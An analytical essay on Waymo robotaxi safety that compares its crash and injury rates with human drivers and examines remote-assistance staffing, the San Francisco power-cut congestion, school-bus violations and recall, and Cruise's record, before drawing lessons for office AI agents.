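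The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% on the same assumptions as in the table. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

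IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures count different crashes, and IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busy districts its cars serve. Waymo's benchmark seems fairer, but the gap shows how much the choice can matter. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on the operators' descriptions of their crashes.

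Automatic emergency braking seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, though some critics think it is the main reason, since many people drive older cars without it, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. But the human benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

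### Which crashes remain

The next table divides most of the injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
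| Secondary crash, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo has almost eliminated injury crashes that involve no other road user. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half the total, and other drivers probably cause most of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Even perfect driving software couldn't prevent every crash in which another driver hits the car from behind.

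In Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, injury crashes were already 80% below the human rate, according to an earlier study summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The reduction has hardly changed since, although the mileage has grown almost 40-fold and the human benchmark has become more refined. Waymo apparently achieved most of the improvement before it removed the drivers, then maintained it as it moved into new cities. Its totals combine all software versions, so they can't show whether the latest version crashes less than earlier ones.

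### Too few miles to compare deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. A fleet with the same rate would, by chance, have at most one about one time in seven. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't a fair benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

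Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled, according to *Data*, an Arizona news report on the company's record. The fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that Waymo also prevents deaths, since the same kinds of crash often cause both, but it doesn't show how many.

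### The people who answer the cars' questions

When the software is uncertain about a scene, it can request advice from a remote assistance agent, but the software still does the driving. Waymo told Congress that its staff had never driven a car remotely on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training.

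Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Hawkins of The Verge.

How often the cars need help is less clear. Senator Markey's office asked seven operators, including Waymo and Tesla, and Markey later called on the companies to be honest about their reliance on people. Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars were giving 400,000 rides a week, so agents could spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each ride. That is enough time for a few quick questions on every ride, or for long ones on a few rides. A taxi driver spends the whole trip driving, so most of this work has disappeared and only a small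 part has moved to remote staff.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding, and many cars did this at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the requests backed up and that slow replies added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

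A support team can be large enough for an ordinary day and still fail in this way. In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes an agent one minute, so about 17 agents can keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, 100 requests arrive each minute, and even a team of 70 can answer only 70 of them. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait about 13 minutes. The team falls behind because the cars need help for the same reason at the same time, which is also the problem that limits voting and backup pumps.

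An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if they handle each car as a separate case.

Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to depots in waves. It then began updating the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The update may well prevent a repeat, but other emergencies could also overload the support staff. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a news report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

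### Driving past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025 several Waymo cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on. According to the recall documents cited in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the company had designed the software to avoid holding up school buses and other priority vehicles. A car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and leave while children were still getting on or off. Individually sensible rules had combined to produce an illegal manoeuvre, which is the kind of interaction Perrow described.

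Waymo received 12 citations in less than two months. It corrected the software on 17 November 2025 and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The recall covered software versions from 20 August, so an update seems to have introduced the fault.

The correction did not end the behaviour. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed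 for part of that period, and a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

In one case after the fix, a person made the mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to investigators' preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A better driving model would have helped only if it had recognised the signals without asking or had remained stopped despite the answer. People break this rule too, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Neither Waymo nor the school districts have given a rate that would allow a comparison with human drivers.

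Nobody was hurt in that incident, so it doesn't appear in the crash statistics. Those statistics also can't show whether a car that crashed should have been driving more cautiously. On 23 January a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo braked from about 17 mph and hit her at under 6 mph, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its own model shows that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison doesn't address the possibility that a careful driver might have slowed down before seeing her. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at the start and end of the day.

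### How Cruise compared

Waymo's results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared about a million of Waymo's early driverless miles in the city with about 750,000 of Cruise's and found that Cruise had more crashes per mile. Cruise's crashes also tended to be more serious. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of its reported crashes might have warranted a police report, compared with 18% to 19% for other operators.

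A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Teoh and colleagues list this among the crashes that damaged public confidence enough to shut down a driverless programme. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The outcome after an impact depends on staff and procedures as well as on driving software. Cruise and Waymo differed in both, so their records can't show how much each contributed.

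IIHS says that other operators don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so nobody outside Tesla can make the same comparison for its robotaxis. Without that mileage, a low number of reported crashes could mean a safe system or a small fleet.

### Fewer injuries and more shared failures

Waymo's record supports both the optimists and the relocation view. The optimists have the stronger case on harm so far. Failures appeared in the support staff and the software updates, but they have been much less harmful than the human errors they replaced. The power cut caused traffic jams, and Waymo says nobody has been hurt in the school-bus violations. The company's cars have avoided an estimated 55 crashes involving serious injury or death.

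More driving is unlikely to cancel this gain. At current rates, injury crashes would increase only if Waymo drove more than five and a half miles for every mile of human driving it replaced. Robotaxi trips do add some risk when they replace a walk or a train journey, or when nobody would otherwise have made the trip.

The main concern is failures that affect many cars at once. A human driver who gets the school-bus rule wrong endangers people on one route, but a faulty update can cause the same error in 3,000 cars. An average over 271 million mostly ordinary miles is weak evidence about a rare emergency in which the whole fleet needs help. According to Infobae, Koopman also argues that company dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams and unusual failures.

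Central control also makes some failures easier to stop. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction zones. No regulator could, in a day, ban from the freeway every human driver who struggles with roadworks. But someone has to notice a problem before it can be fixed, and IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Its researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

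### Why office agents are different

Waymo's cars do one job on streets the company has selected, while an office agent may receive almost any request, and its operator may connect it to new tools every month. Waymo's record becomes more relevant as a firm narrows the agent's job, for example by letting it handle only refunds below a certain amount.

Crashes are also much easier to count than office mistakes. A car's sensors record the impact, the law requires a report, and police records provide a baseline for human drivers. Most firms have no comparable record of how often their clerks pay the wrong refund, so they can't tell whether an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong is more accurate than the clerks it replaced.

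Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and the public could first ride in its driverless cars 11 years later. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with a trained operator ready to take over. When the operator took over, the company could simulate what would have happened otherwise and count any crash the operator had prevented. An insurer could copy this by having an agent propose a decision on every claim while clerks continued to make the real ones. It would need to run this trial long enough to observe rare errors, and repeat much of the work whenever the AI company replaced the model. Waymo, by contrast, controls its own software and tests each new version before releasing it to the fleet.

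A firm can more easily overlook the risk that Waymo met in San Francisco. If an agent processes 10,000 invoices a day and refers 2% of them to clerks who can each check 100 a day, the firm needs two clerks. If a supplier that sends a tenth of the invoices changes its format overnight and the agent refers all of that supplier's invoices, the firm will need 12 clerks the next morning.
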